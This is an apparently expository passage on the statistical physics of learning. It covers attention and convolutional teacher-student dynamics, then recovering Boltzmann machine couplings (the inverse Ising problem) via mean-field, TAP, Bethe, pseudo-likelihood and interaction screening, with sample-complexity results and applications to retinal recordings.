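Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the input. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) derives exact equations for convolutional students and for locally connected students, which have separate weights at each position. With three student filters, two teacher filters and four positions, the convolutional student has 6 overlaps with the teacher and the locally connected one has 24. The paper illustrates the equations with single training runs that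 use filters of 1,000 weights.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies one attention layer with a single trainable weight vector. Its input is a sequence of L tokens, each a random vector with d components, and the target depends on the projection of every token onto one hidden direction. The average loss depends on only L + 1 numbers: the weight vector's overlap with that direction and one number per position for the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence.

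The information exponent now counts the total degree over all tokens, so a product of two tokens' projections has exponent 2. Without positional encoding, the attention layer needs on the order of d examples for exponent 1, d log² d for exponent 2 and d^(k−1) for a higher exponent k. Positional encoding can lower the exponent but never raises it. For many targets, the attention layer learns faster than a fully connected network by a factor proportional to L. But the loss can have local minima, and gradient descent does not always separate the tokens' content from their positions.

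The number of order parameters can also depend on which quantities the student trains. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) studies more general models, whose attention matrices determine how strongly the tokens attend to one another. When online gradient descent is applied directly to these matrices, it follows equations for finitely many order parameters.

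## Recovering the couplings of a Boltzmann machine

So far the teacher has labelled inputs, and the student has learned from the labels. If the teacher is a Boltzmann machine, it supplies samples of its own states instead, and the student has to recover the couplings behind them. Physicists call this the inverse Ising problem, because the usual problem for the Ising model, a set of spins with pairwise couplings, runs from known couplings to the behaviour of the spins. The Ising model is the same thing as a fully visible Boltzmann machine, as *Sample-Efficient L0-L2 Constrained Structure Learning of Sparse Ising Models* (2020) notes. "Fully visible" means that every sample contains the state of every neuron. The probability of a configuration is

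P(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs and hᵢ is the field on neuron i. The temperature is 1 here. Samples depend only on the ratios of couplings and fields to the temperature, so no method can recover the temperature separately.

### The learning rule

The student looks for the couplings and fields that make the observed samples most probable. For independent samples, the logarithm of their joint probability, divided by their number, is

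L = Σ Jᵢⱼ ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_data + Σ hᵢ ⟨sᵢ⟩_data − ln Z,

where ⟨ ⟩_data is the average over the samples. The derivative of ln Z with respect to Jᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ in the model. Gradient ascent on L with learning rate η therefore changes each coupling by

ΔJᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_model),

and each field by the corresponding difference between the averages of sᵢ. The rule comes from Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*. It does not require the network to propagate error derivatives explicitly, as backpropagation does, a point that Hinton's article *Boltzmann Machines* emphasizes.

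Two neurons with coupling J and no fields have correlation ⟨s₁s₂⟩ = tanh J. If they agree in 75% of the samples, the observed correlation is 0.5. Starting from J = 0 with η = 1, the first four steps of the learning rule give J = 0.5, 0.538, 0.547 and 0.549, and J converges to artanh(0.5) ≈ 0.549.

The solution, if it exists, is unique because L is strictly concave. Along any direction in the space of couplings and fields, the second derivative of L is minus the variance, in the model, of a linear combination of the sᵢ and the sᵢsⱼ. This variance is positive because no such combination has the same value in all configurations. With too few samples, the maximum can lie at infinity. For example, if two neurons agree in every sample, increasing the coupling between them always raises L. A penalty on large couplings keeps the estimate finite.

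### Direct couplings and correlations

Couplings can't be inferred reliably from each pair's correlation alone, because two neurons can be correlated without being coupled. For example, in a chain of three neurons, 1 is coupled to 2 and 2 to 3, both with strength 0.549, while 1 and 3 have no coupling. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Using only the correlation between 1 and 3 would give a coupling of artanh(0.25) = 0.255 instead of zero.

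The correlation between neurons 1 and 3 comes entirely from neuron 2. Among samples with the same value of s₂, neurons 1 and 3 are independent. A coupling describes the dependence that remains once all the other neurons are known, so the fit to all three neurons gives J₁₃ = 0. If the data omit neuron 2, the correct coupling for a model of the other two is 0.255, even though they are not directly connected.

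### The cost of the exact solution

The model's correlations are sums over 2^N configurations, and the student must recompute them after every change of the couplings. With 20 neurons, each sum has about a million terms. With 64, a computer that handles a billion configurations per second would need almost 600 years for one step.

Monte Carlo sampling can replace the sum, but each step then needs its own simulation. In *Boltzmann Machine Learning with a Parallel, Persistent Markov chain Monte Carlo method*, Miyazawa (2026) shortened these simulations for models of protein sequences by running about a hundred Markov chains in parallel and continuing each from its last state. This works only if the model changes slightly between updates, and chains of finite length leave a bias that is hard to estimate. Miyazawa still chose sampling because the faster approximations, although good at finding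 which positions interact, typically reproduce the observed pair frequencies less well.

Most of the literature is about those faster approximations. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, review them and compare their accuracy.

### Naive mean field and the TAP correction

Naive mean field replaces the fluctuating input from the other neurons with its average. If mᵢ is the average of sᵢ, then mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ), or

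hᵢ = artanh mᵢ − Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ.

In any Boltzmann distribution, the covariance Cᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ − mᵢmⱼ equals the rate at which mᵢ changes with hⱼ. The entries of the inverse matrix C⁻¹ are therefore the rates at which hᵢ changes with mⱼ. According to the mean-field equation, this rate is −Jᵢⱼ for two different neurons, and so

Jᵢⱼ = −(C⁻¹)ᵢⱼ.

The covariance matrix goes in and all the couplings come out, after about N³ operations.

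For two neurons with correlation c and no fields, the formula gives c/(1−c²). At c = 0.5 this is 0.667, which is 21% above the exact 0.549. At c = 0.1 it is 0.1010 against an exact 0.1003, an error of 0.7%. For weak couplings the relative error is about 2c²/3. In the chain of three, the formula overestimates the two real couplings at 0.667 but gives exactly zero between the ends, so it still separates direct from indirect dependence.

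The theory is also internally inconsistent. It requires the diagonal entries of C⁻¹ to be 1/(1−mᵢ²), which is 1 for the two neurons, but they are actually 1.33. Nguyen and colleagues see no canonical way to resolve this, and the usual practice is to ignore the diagonal.

Part of the trouble is that a neuron influences its neighbours, whose averages then act back on it as if they were an outside input. In 1977 Thouless, Anderson and Palmer subtracted this reaction, which gives the TAP equation

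mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ − mᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1−mⱼ²)).

The couplings now follow from a quadratic equation for each pair,

(C⁻¹)ᵢⱼ = −Jᵢⱼ − 2Jᵢⱼ² mᵢmⱼ.

Suppose that two neurons are each on 75% of the time and agree in 70% of the samples. The exact coupling is 0.245, while naive mean field gives 0.278 and TAP gives 0.247. If the average states are zero, the extra term disappears and TAP gives the same value as naive mean field, so its estimate for the pair with correlation 0.5 is still 0.667. For some negative couplings, the quadratic equation has no real solution. TAP works best when every neuron has many weak couplings of random sign. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, it becomes exact in the large-size limit, as long as the couplings are too weak to split the states into separate groups.

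### The Bethe approximation

Naive mean field treats the neurons as independent when it computes the entropy. The Bethe approximation gives every coupled pair its own joint distribution:

P(s) = Πᵢ pᵢ(sᵢ) × Π pᵢⱼ(sᵢ,sⱼ)/[pᵢ(sᵢ)pⱼ(sⱼ)],

with the second product over the coupled pairs. The same covariance matrix goes in, and if the average states are zero the result is

Jᵢⱼ = −½ arsinh[2(C⁻¹)ᵢⱼ].

For two neurons with correlation 0.5 this is exactly 0.549. The approximation is exact whenever the couplings form a tree (a graph without loops), as in the chain. Trees were solved first, in 1968, when Chow and Liu showed that the best-fitting tree is the one whose connected pairs share the most information in total. Standard algorithms find it quickly.

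Loops, particularly short ones, cause errors in the Bethe formula. If three neurons are all coupled to one another with strength 0.5, each pair has a correlation of 0.615. From these correlations, the Bethe formula gives a coupling of 0.578, which is 16% too high but better than naive mean field's 0.716. Belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm, can compute the Bethe couplings step by step, but it sometimes fails to converge even where the formula gives a reasonable answer.

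Two further methods improve on these formulas. The expansion of Vitor Sessak and Rémi Monasson assumes small correlations. In its simplified form, it adds the naive mean-field coupling to the coupling the pair would have in isolation, then subtracts the part counted in both. The adaptive cluster expansion of Simona Cocco and Monasson solves small groups of neurons exactly and enlarges them until doing so no longer changes the entropy noticeably. It can handle short loops, but the computation doubles with each neuron added to a group.

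### Pseudo-likelihood

All these formulas approximate the Boltzmann distribution. Pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag developed in 1974, needs no such approximation because it predicts one neuron at a time. If all other neurons are known, neuron i is on with probability

1/(1 + e^(−2θᵢ)), where θᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ.

Z cancels because it is the same whether neuron i is on or off. For each neuron, the student maximizes the average log-probability of its observed state. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the other neurons as predictors and the couplings as coefficients. The N regressions can run in parallel. They give two estimates of each coupling, one from each neuron it connects, which are usually averaged.

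With unlimited samples from the Boltzmann distribution, this procedure returns the true couplings. The average log-probability is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. The true couplings achieve this at any coupling strength because the formula above is the exact conditional probability. No other couplings predict the same probabilities for all configurations of the other neurons. With finite data, the estimate differs somewhat from the maximum of L.

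The exact likelihood requires a sum over 2^N configurations and depends on the data only through averages and pair correlations. These statistics determine the couplings, but *Interaction Screening* (Vuffray, Misra and colleagues, 2016) cites proofs that using them to find even which neurons are coupled is computationally intractable in general. Pseudo-likelihood avoids the sum by using the complete samples, including correlations among three or more neurons, and needs only an average over the data.

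In a sparse network, most couplings are zero, and one also wants to know which ones are not. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values |Jᵢⱼ| sets many estimates exactly to zero. For years researchers believed that pseudo-likelihood with this penalty failed for strong couplings. In *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models*, Lokhov, Vuffray and colleagues (2016) proved that, with enough samples, it recovers exactly the right graph with high probability if one discards the weak couplings after the fit. The threshold is half the magnitude of the weakest nonzero true coupling. They suspect that earlier tests failed because the number of samples stayed fixed while the couplings grew stronger. At strong coupling, most samples are copies of a few low-energy states and contain little information.

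### Interaction screening

Vuffray and colleagues proposed a different objective for each neuron, to be minimized over its field and couplings:

Sᵢ = average over the samples of exp(−hᵢsᵢ − Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

At the true couplings, the exponential cancels the factor in the Boltzmann weight that contains neuron i, so the reweighted neuron behaves as if it had no connections. Its weighted correlation with every other neuron is therefore zero. These correlations are, up to sign, the derivatives of Sᵢ, and since Sᵢ is convex, the true couplings minimize it. Z only contributes a constant factor to Sᵢ, so it does not have to be computed.

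For two neurons that agree in 75% of the samples, the objective is 0.75e^(−J) + 0.25e^J. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at J = 0.549, where both are 0.433.

As with pseudo-likelihood, the recovery is exact only for unlimited data from a network with pairwise couplings. The table applies each method to exact correlations, so that no sampling error enters:

| Method | Two neurons (true value 0.549) | Ends of the chain (0) | Triangle (0.5) |
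|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mean field, TAP | 0.667 | 0 | 0.716 |
| Bethe | 0.549 | 0 | 0.578 |
| Sessak–Monasson, simplified | 0.549 | −0.011 | 0.444 |
| Pseudo-likelihood, interaction screening | 0.549 | 0 | 0.5 |

Lokhov and colleagues later replaced Sᵢ with its logarithm, which leaves the minimum in the same place but changes the effect of the penalty. In their tests, the new version outperformed pseudo-likelihood, though they could prove only a weaker guarantee for it.

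*Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models* (2026) studies reconstruction from more than pair correlations but less than complete samples. If a polynomial of degree d can replace the exponential in Sᵢ, the student needs only correlations among groups of up to roughly d neurons.

### Tests on simulated networks

Nguyen and colleagues drew 15,000 samples from networks of 64 neurons with known couplings. When the couplings were weak, sampling noise limited almost every method equally. The adaptive cluster expansion did better on sparse networks, but only because it assumes that many couplings are zero. When the couplings were strong, pseudo-likelihood was the most accurate method on the fully connected network. More samples reduced its error, but the other methods' errors remained because they came from the approximations those methods make.

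Bae, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition*. They compared naive mean field with pseudo-likelihood on square lattices and random graphs of 64 spins, using 20,000 samples each. Pseudo-likelihood was at least as accurate at every temperature. The penalty on absolute values lowered its error further when all the nonzero couplings were equal, but not consistently when they were random.

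Tests also covered spins that can take the value 0 as well as ±1. Near a first-order transition to a phase in which most spins are 0, even pseudo-likelihood did little better than setting all couplings to zero, because a spin in state 0 gives no information about its couplings.

*Spatially Resolved Reconstruction of Ising Couplings in Tunable Colloidal Artificial Spin Lattices* (2026) proposes a way to check inferred couplings in experiments, where the true couplings are unknown. The spins are colloidal particles in a single buckled layer, and the couplings are inferred by maximum likelihood. In simulations, the spread of the inferred couplings converges steadily to its true value as the data set grows, so an experimenter can see whether the spread has stopped changing as data are added. The reconstruction was reliable for couplings up to about the thermal energy (J of about 1 in the units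 used here).

### Samples from separate states

Strong couplings cause a further problem when the states split into groups that the dynamics rarely moves between. Mean-field equations describe one group at a time, while the measured correlations may mix several. In the uniform magnet at T = 0.5, the pair coupling divided by the temperature is 2/N. Suppose half the samples have magnetization 0.958 and half have −0.958. Across all samples, every pair of spins has a correlation of about 0.92, so naive mean field infers couplings of 12/N, six times too large. Within either half, the covariances are tiny and the same formula gives the correct 2/N. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend first sorting the samples into clusters and then solving the equations for all clusters jointly.

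According to Bae and colleagues, every method is biased if the data miss some groups of configurations entirely. A Hopfield network that starts near one pattern and stays there produces such data. For this case, Nguyen and colleagues describe a likelihood in which the partition function Z includes only configurations near the observed ones. It is not known whether this works for couplings in general.

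### Couplings from time series

One neuron can have a synapse onto another without receiving one back. In the kinetic Ising model, Jᵢⱼ is the influence of neuron j on neuron i and may differ from Jⱼᵢ. At each time step, all neurons update simultaneously by the Hopfield network's noisy rule, with the input to neuron i, θᵢ(t) = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ(t), computed from the states one step earlier. With asymmetric couplings, the network settles into a steady state that is not a Boltzmann distribution and generally has no known formula.

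Suppose neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with strength 0.549, neuron 2 has no influence on neuron 1, and there are no fields. Neuron 1 is then random at every step, and neuron 2 tends to copy neuron 1's previous state. Their states at the same moment are uncorrelated, so fitting the equilibrium model to snapshots gives zero coupling. The snapshots would have the same statistics if neuron 2 drove neuron 1 instead. The time-delayed correlations show the direction, because ⟨s₂(t+1)s₁(t)⟩ is 0.5 and ⟨s₁(t+1)s₂(t)⟩ is zero.

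In general, there are twice as many couplings as equal-time pair correlations. A time series supplies the missing information and also makes the calculation easy. The probability of the whole series is a product of one-step probabilities, none of which contains an unknown Z, and gradient ascent gives

ΔJᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢ(t+1)sⱼ(t)⟩ − ⟨tanh θᵢ(t) sⱼ(t)⟩),

with both averages over the recorded steps. This is again logistic regression, now of each neuron's next state on the present state of the network. It is the exact maximum likelihood, whereas the regression for equilibrium samples only replaces it. For the two neurons it gives 0.549 in one direction and 0 in the other.

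Mean-field theory gives a shortcut here too, J = A⁻¹DC⁻¹, where D is the matrix of time-delayed covariances and A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1−mᵢ². In the example this gives 0.5, which is too low. Mézard and Sakellariou (2011), in *Exact mean field inference in asymmetric kinetic Ising systems*, found a version that is exact for large, fully connected networks in which Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are independent. The input to each neuron is then a sum of many small terms and has a Gaussian distribution, so the method can average over its fluctuations instead of neglecting them. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that naive mean field underestimates the couplings of such networks and that the Gaussian version corrects this, although its iterations converge very slowly when the couplings are strong.

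Real neurons do not all update at the same time. If one randomly chosen neuron updates at a time and keeps its old state, it cannot be identified from the record, so the likelihood has to sum over every neuron it could have been. *Maximum likelihood reconstruction for Ising models with asynchronous updates* (2012) explains that with symmetric couplings, this asynchronous model leads back to the equilibrium distribution. Time-series methods therefore work for both symmetric and asymmetric couplings, as *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* (2020) shows for mean-field inference. On a network with fully asymmetric couplings, the asynchronous version worked much better than the equilibrium version. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) reviews how neuroscientists also use the fitted couplings to calculate the network's entropy production, which measures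 how far its activity is from being reversible in time.

Sometimes only snapshots are available, for example when measuring a cell destroys it. *Inferring the parameters of a Markov process from snapshots* (2017) finds that the kinetic model then needs more samples than the equilibrium one, though fewer if one already knows which couplings are nonzero. Correlations among three neurons contain some of the missing information, but they are usually small. Nguyen and colleagues suggest intervening in the network instead. In the two-neuron example, holding neuron 1 on raises the average state of neuron 2 from 0 to 0.5, while holding neuron 2 on leaves neuron 1 unchanged.

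## How many samples the recovery needs

Pseudo-likelihood and interaction screening recover the teacher's couplings exactly only when the number of independent samples, M, is unlimited. How many samples the student needs in practice depends on whether it has to find the graph (which pairs of neurons are coupled) or estimate the couplings' strengths. Finding the graph of a sparse network can take far fewer samples than there are neurons, while estimating the couplings of a dense network accurately takes hundreds of samples per neuron.

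### Weak couplings and the logarithm of N

Suppose one of N neurons has a weak coupling J to one other neuron and none to the rest. The correlation between the two is about J. With M samples, the neuron's measured correlations with all the others are random numbers with standard deviation 1/√M, and the largest is about √(2 ln N/M). The real coupling stands out if M exceeds about 2 ln N/J². For J = 0.1, this is about 1,400 samples for a thousand neurons and 2,800 for a million.

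No method can do much better. Santhanam and Wainwright (2009), in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions*, considered all networks in which each neuron has at most d neighbours. They proved that if M is too small, every method picks the wrong graph with probability at least ½ for some network in this class. In particular, M must exceed

ln N/(2J tanh J),

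where J is the strength of the weakest coupling. For a thousand neurons and J = 0.1, this is about 350 samples. The bound holds even if the student knows how strong the couplings are and only has to find out where they are.

M must also exceed

e^(ω/4) dJ ln(Nd/4 − 1)/(128 e^(3J/2)),

where ω is the largest total coupling strength at any one neuron. If all couplings are equal, ω is the coupling strength times the number of neighbours, and the required number of samples grows exponentially with it. The constants are loose, however. For a thousand neurons with couplings of 1, the expression is less than one sample at 4 neighbours and about 14,000 at 40. To avoid exponential growth, the couplings have to shrink as 1/d when neurons have more neighbours. Every method then needs at least on the order of d² ln N samples.

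### Why strong couplings hide the graph

Two neurons with coupling J disagree in a fraction 1/(1 + e^(2J)) of samples, which is about one in 400 at J = 3 and one in 3,000 at J = 4. A data set of 100 samples will probably contain no disagreement in either case, so the two couplings cannot be distinguished.

Strong couplings can also hide which pairs are coupled. In an example from Santhanam and Wainwright, two of the three pairs among three neurons are strongly coupled, forming a chain, and the student has to find the uncoupled pair. Whichever pair it is, all three neurons agree in nearly every sample, so the informative samples are those in which one neuron deviates. That neuron is almost always an end of the chain, because flipping an end violates one coupling and flipping the middle neuron violates two. On average, it takes about 600 samples for both ends to deviate at least once at J =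 3, and about 33,000 at J = 5.

Negative couplings can reduce the number of samples needed. Lokhov and colleagues compare a chain of three neurons with a triangle. If the couplings are positive, both have the same two lowest-energy states, with all neurons equal. If the couplings are negative, the chain has two lowest-energy states and the triangle has six, so a few samples are enough to distinguish them. In their simulations, square lattices with only positive couplings needed more samples than lattices with couplings of both signs, although independent samples are far easier to draw from the positive ones.

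### How close the algorithms come

Lokhov and colleagues measured the smallest M at which each method recovered the entire graph in 45 out of 45 trials. As the networks grew, M increased in proportion to ln N. To study strong couplings, they used networks of only 16 neurons, for which they could list all configurations and so draw independent samples. The required M then grew as e^(cγ), where γ is the largest coupling times the largest number of neighbours:

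| Method | Proved to be enough | Measured in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-likelihood | e^(8γ) | e^(5.2γ) |
| Interaction screening | e^(6γ) | e^(4.5γ) |
| Interaction screening, logarithmic version | e^(10γ) | e^(3.8γ) |

On a lattice with four neighbours per neuron, raising all couplings by 0.25 raises γ by 1. According to the measured exponents, recovery then needs about 180 times as many samples with pseudo-likelihood and 45 times as many with the logarithmic version.

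One method, which takes exponentially long to run, needs at most e^(4γ) samples, so the best possible c is at most 4. Lokhov and colleagues put the lower limit on the best possible c at 1, although the exponent in the 2009 theorem above is only ¼. Of the three methods, only the logarithmic version had a c below 4.

The hardest test was a lattice of positive couplings with one weak negative coupling, which offsets the correlation that the rest of the lattice creates between the two neurons it connects. In the four other test networks, pseudo-likelihood and the logarithmic version scaled similarly. The ranking in the table therefore depends on one small network, and harder networks may exist.

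Other algorithms also need only on the order of ln N samples if the number of neighbours is limited. *Logistic-Regression with peer-group effects via inference in higher order Ising models* (2020) reports that later work reduced their running time and the number of samples they need.

Lokhov and colleagues also tested the methods on a D-Wave quantum annealer, a physical device whose graph is known. Its output roughly follows a Boltzmann distribution at low temperature. With 500,000 samples of 62 of its quantum bits, a suitable threshold on the logarithmic version's estimates could perfectly separate real connections from absent ones. No threshold did this for pseudo-likelihood, though it made only a few errors. A mean-field formula produced many false connections and missed many real ones.

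All these tests used samples from equilibrium, or close to it. Before it settles, a network that starts in a random state passes through many configurations in which coupled neurons are in opposite states. In 2021 Arkopal Dutt and colleagues found that sampling such dynamics far from equilibrium can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed.

### Why linear regression can find the graph

Pseudo-likelihood predicts each neuron with logistic regression, which is the correct model. Linear regression is the wrong model, because a weighted sum of the other neurons is not a probability, but it can still find the graph. In the chain of three neurons with couplings of 0.549, linear regression with unlimited data predicts each end neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 for the middle neuron and exactly 0 for the other end. It predicts the middle neuron with a coefficient of 0.4 for each end. These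 coefficients differ from the couplings, but they are zero only between the two ends, which are not coupled.

The same happens on any tree without fields. Regressing neuron i on its neighbours alone leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every neighbour. A more distant neuron k depends on neuron i and its neighbours only through the neighbour on the path to k, and the average of s_k given that neighbour's state is a multiple of that state. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with s_k too, so adding neuron k to the regression gives it a coefficient of zero. This argument can fail on graphs with loops.

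In *Ising Model Selection Using $\ell_1$-Regularized Linear Regression*, Meng, Obuchi and Kabashima (2021) used the replica method to calculate how many samples linear regression needs to recover the graph of couplings. They studied random graphs in which every neuron has the same number of neighbours and short loops are rare, with couplings weak enough to keep the network in its disordered high-temperature phase. For N neurons, linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients finds the graph using on the order of ln N samples, as logistic regression does.

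Without the penalty, M has to grow in proportion to N. Abbara, Kabashima and colleagues (2019), in *Learning performance in inverse Ising problems with sparse teacher couplings*, calculated that pseudo-likelihood finds the graph of a sparse, tree-like network if M exceeds 2N. The estimates for absent couplings are random numbers of order 1/√N, so they become easier to tell apart from the real couplings as N grows. But there are about N of them for each neuron, and fitting them all overfits the samples, which makes the estimates of the real couplings too strong. Lokhov and colleagues refit only the couplings that survive the threshold, which leaves few parameters to overfit.

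The threshold of 2N is the capacity of the perceptron. With fewer samples, some set of weights almost surely predicts the neuron correctly in every sample, so the pseudo-likelihood has no finite maximum.

### Learning curves for dense networks

In a dense network, every pair of neurons has a coupling, so there is no graph to find. Suppose the couplings are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance b²/N. This is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at temperature 1/b, which is outside the spin-glass phase if b < 1. From here on, α = M/N is the number of samples per neuron.

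The replica method gives the student's error if one treats the couplings of one neuron as the weights to learn. Berg (2016), in *Statistical mechanics of the inverse Ising problem and the optimal objective function*, and Bachschmid-Romano and Opper (2017), in *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem*, used it to find the best objective. They considered every objective that treats the neurons separately and depends only on sᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is the input to neuron i computed with the student's couplings. The best one is the average over the samples of

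(sᵢθᵢ − δ)²,

where δ is a number that depends on α and b. Since sᵢ² = 1, this equals (θᵢ − δsᵢ)², so the best method is again linear regression. The reason is that the input to a neuron in a dense network is the sum of many small terms. For a given state of the neuron it has a Gaussian distribution, for which least squares is well suited.

With many samples, δ approaches 1 + b². With few samples it is smaller, which shrinks the estimated couplings towards zero. The student can estimate b from the data. According to Bachschmid-Romano and Opper, the smallest mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the true couplings, is

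k/(α − 1 + k), with k = (b + 1/b)².

Naive mean field amounts to the same regression with a different δ, and its error is

1/(α−1)² + kα²/(α−1)³.

An error of 1 is what the student would get by setting all couplings to zero:

| Samples per neuron | Best objective, b = 0.8 | Mean field, b = 0.8 | Best objective, b = 0.2 | Mean field, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 18 | 0.96 | 109 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 11 |
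| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Mean field is useless with few samples because it inverts the measured correlation matrix, which becomes singular at α = 1. With many samples, its error approaches k/α, the same as for the best objective. Pseudo-likelihood is slightly worse. At b = 0.6, its error approaches 5.20/α, compared with 5.14/α for the other two, and simulations agree with both values. To reduce the typical error to 10% of the typical coupling, the best objective needs about 420 samples per neuron at b = 0.8 and 2,700 at b = 0.2.

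The choice of objective matters little once the student uses a suitable penalty. In simulations of 100 neurons with a penalty on the squared couplings, Berg found that pseudo-likelihood and interaction screening came within 2–3% of the best objective. The penalty also lets all three objectives work with fewer samples than neurons. Without it, the algorithms for pseudo-likelihood and interaction screening failed below α = 3.

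Berg's formulas rely on an expansion for weak couplings and deviate from the simulations as b increases. Bachschmid-Romano and Opper instead used the cavity method, which removes one neuron and calculates how the remaining network acts on it. Their predictions matched simulations throughout the range they tested, up to b = 0.8. They had earlier done a similar calculation for time series from the kinetic Ising model, where the theory is simpler because the inputs are Gaussian from the start.

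### The best temperature

Lowering the temperature multiplies all couplings by the same factor. In the dense network this helps the student, because k falls until b reaches 1. But in a sparse network with strong couplings, it makes the required number of samples grow exponentially. Samples are most informative at an intermediate temperature.

Ashraf (2026) studied this in *Consensus in Effective Model Inference for Disordered Ising Systems*, using a square lattice of 2,500 spins at temperatures from 1.60 to 3.00. Without disorder, the magnetic transition of this lattice is at about 2.28. Each teacher had 5,000 random couplings, drawn uniformly between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where δ now denotes the strength of the disorder. Each student received 100 configurations and fitted a single coupling for the whole lattice instead of recovering all 5,000.

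The students' estimates varied least near the transition. At δ = 0.5, their standard deviation was 0.0053 there and 0.0060 at both ends of the temperature range. This is partly because one sample's information about a uniform coupling is proportional to the variance of the energy, which peaks near the transition. The students used only about 15% of this information at the transition, because they used counts of the states of each spin and its four neighbours but not the positions of these patterns on the lattice.

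The students' shared estimate was more accurate at higher temperatures. It averaged 0.951 at T = 1.60 and 0.989 at T = 3.00, while the true couplings had mean 1. The estimates were low because a spin's response levels off when its input is strong, so a mixture of strong and weak couplings has less effect than equal couplings with the same mean. More data do not remove this bias, which at T = 1.60 was about eight times the spread among the students.

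### Known couplings on a colloidal lattice

*Spatially Resolved Reconstruction of Ising Couplings in Tunable Colloidal Artificial Spin Lattices* fits every coupling separately. Its simulations used a triangular lattice of 331 spins with known couplings. The student was given the pairs of neighbouring spins and estimated only their coupling strengths. Even when the average coupling was weaker than the thermal energy, reducing the relative error below 0.1 took more than 10,000 samples. With stronger couplings, the error stayed above 0.2 and fell only slowly as the data set grew.

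For weak couplings, a simple estimate gives a similar number. With 10,000 samples, the noise in each measured correlation is about 0.01, or 10% of a coupling of 0.1.

The experiments provided fewer than 10,000 independent samples. For the least compressed lattice, the analysis used 6,000 images, from 300 seconds of video at 20 frames per second. Successive images were not independent, because the spins' correlation with their earlier states took about 0.4 seconds to decay. The recording therefore spanned only about 800 of these relaxation times.

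## Recovered couplings in neurons and proteins

Biologists have no list of true couplings for living systems, so they test a Boltzmann machine fitted to neurons or proteins on properties they did not use in the fit, such as the frequency of whole firing patterns or the folded shape of a protein.

### Spikes as spins

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 ganglion cells in a salamander retina while it was shown natural movies. Ganglion cells are the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and gave each cell a spin of +1 if it fired in a window and −1 if it stayed silent, so each window supplies one sample of all 40 spins.

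Most pairs of cells were nearly independent, with 90% of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten cells fired in the same window several times a minute. Independent cells with the same firing rates would do so about once in three weeks.

To test whether the weak pair correlations could explain this, Schneidman and colleagues fitted fully visible Boltzmann machines to groups of 10 cells. The fit reproduces every firing rate and every pair correlation. Of all distributions that do so, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy and thus the least additional structure, so neuroscientists call it the pairwise maximum entropy model. Its 10 fields and 45 couplings predict the frequencies of all 1,024 firing patterns. For common patterns, the predictions were within 10% of the measured rates. The independent model predicted that one pattern with five active cells would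 occur once in three years, but it occurred once a minute.

Correlations of any order lower the entropy of a group of cells below what it would be if the cells were independent. In groups of 10 cells, the pairwise model accounted for about 90% of this reduction. Results were similar in guinea pig retinas, and in cultured cortical neurons the model accounted for over 95%.

Schneidman and colleagues also extrapolated to larger groups. The reduction in entropy grew as N², while the entropy of independent cells grows as N, so the two would become equal at about 200 cells, leaving no entropy. Because the couplings had mixed signs, they expected many local energy minima, as in a Hopfield network, rather than a freeze into one pattern. These minima would let the brain infer the state of some cells from the others.

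### Why small groups flatter the model

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that a good fit to 10 cells is almost guaranteed. Let p be the average probability that a cell fires in a window. If Np is much smaller than 1, most windows contain no spikes and very few contain three. The independent model is inaccurate when two cells fire together, so its error is of order (Np)². The pairwise model captures pairs and is inaccurate only when three or more cells fire together, so its error is of order (Np)³. It therefore misses a share of the correlation structure proportional to (N−2)p, whatever the true distribution.

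For the groups of 10 cells, Roudi and colleagues estimated Np at about 0.35. The approximation therefore breaks down near N = 1/p, or about 29 cells, and the extrapolation to 200 cells is far beyond that size.

In such small groups, the couplings also add almost no information beyond the pair statistics. With states written as 0 and 1, the coupling between two cells is approximately the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that both fire divided by the product of their separate firing probabilities, so it can be computed from those two cells alone. Shorter windows make p smaller and improve the fit, but successive windows are then correlated, which the model ignores.

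### What larger recordings showed

*Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) used Monte Carlo sampling to extend the fits to 40 cells. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues extended them to 120 cells, using 297 repeats of a 19-second movie. Their model, fitted to 90% of the repeats, described the other 10% equally well, so overfitting does not explain their results.

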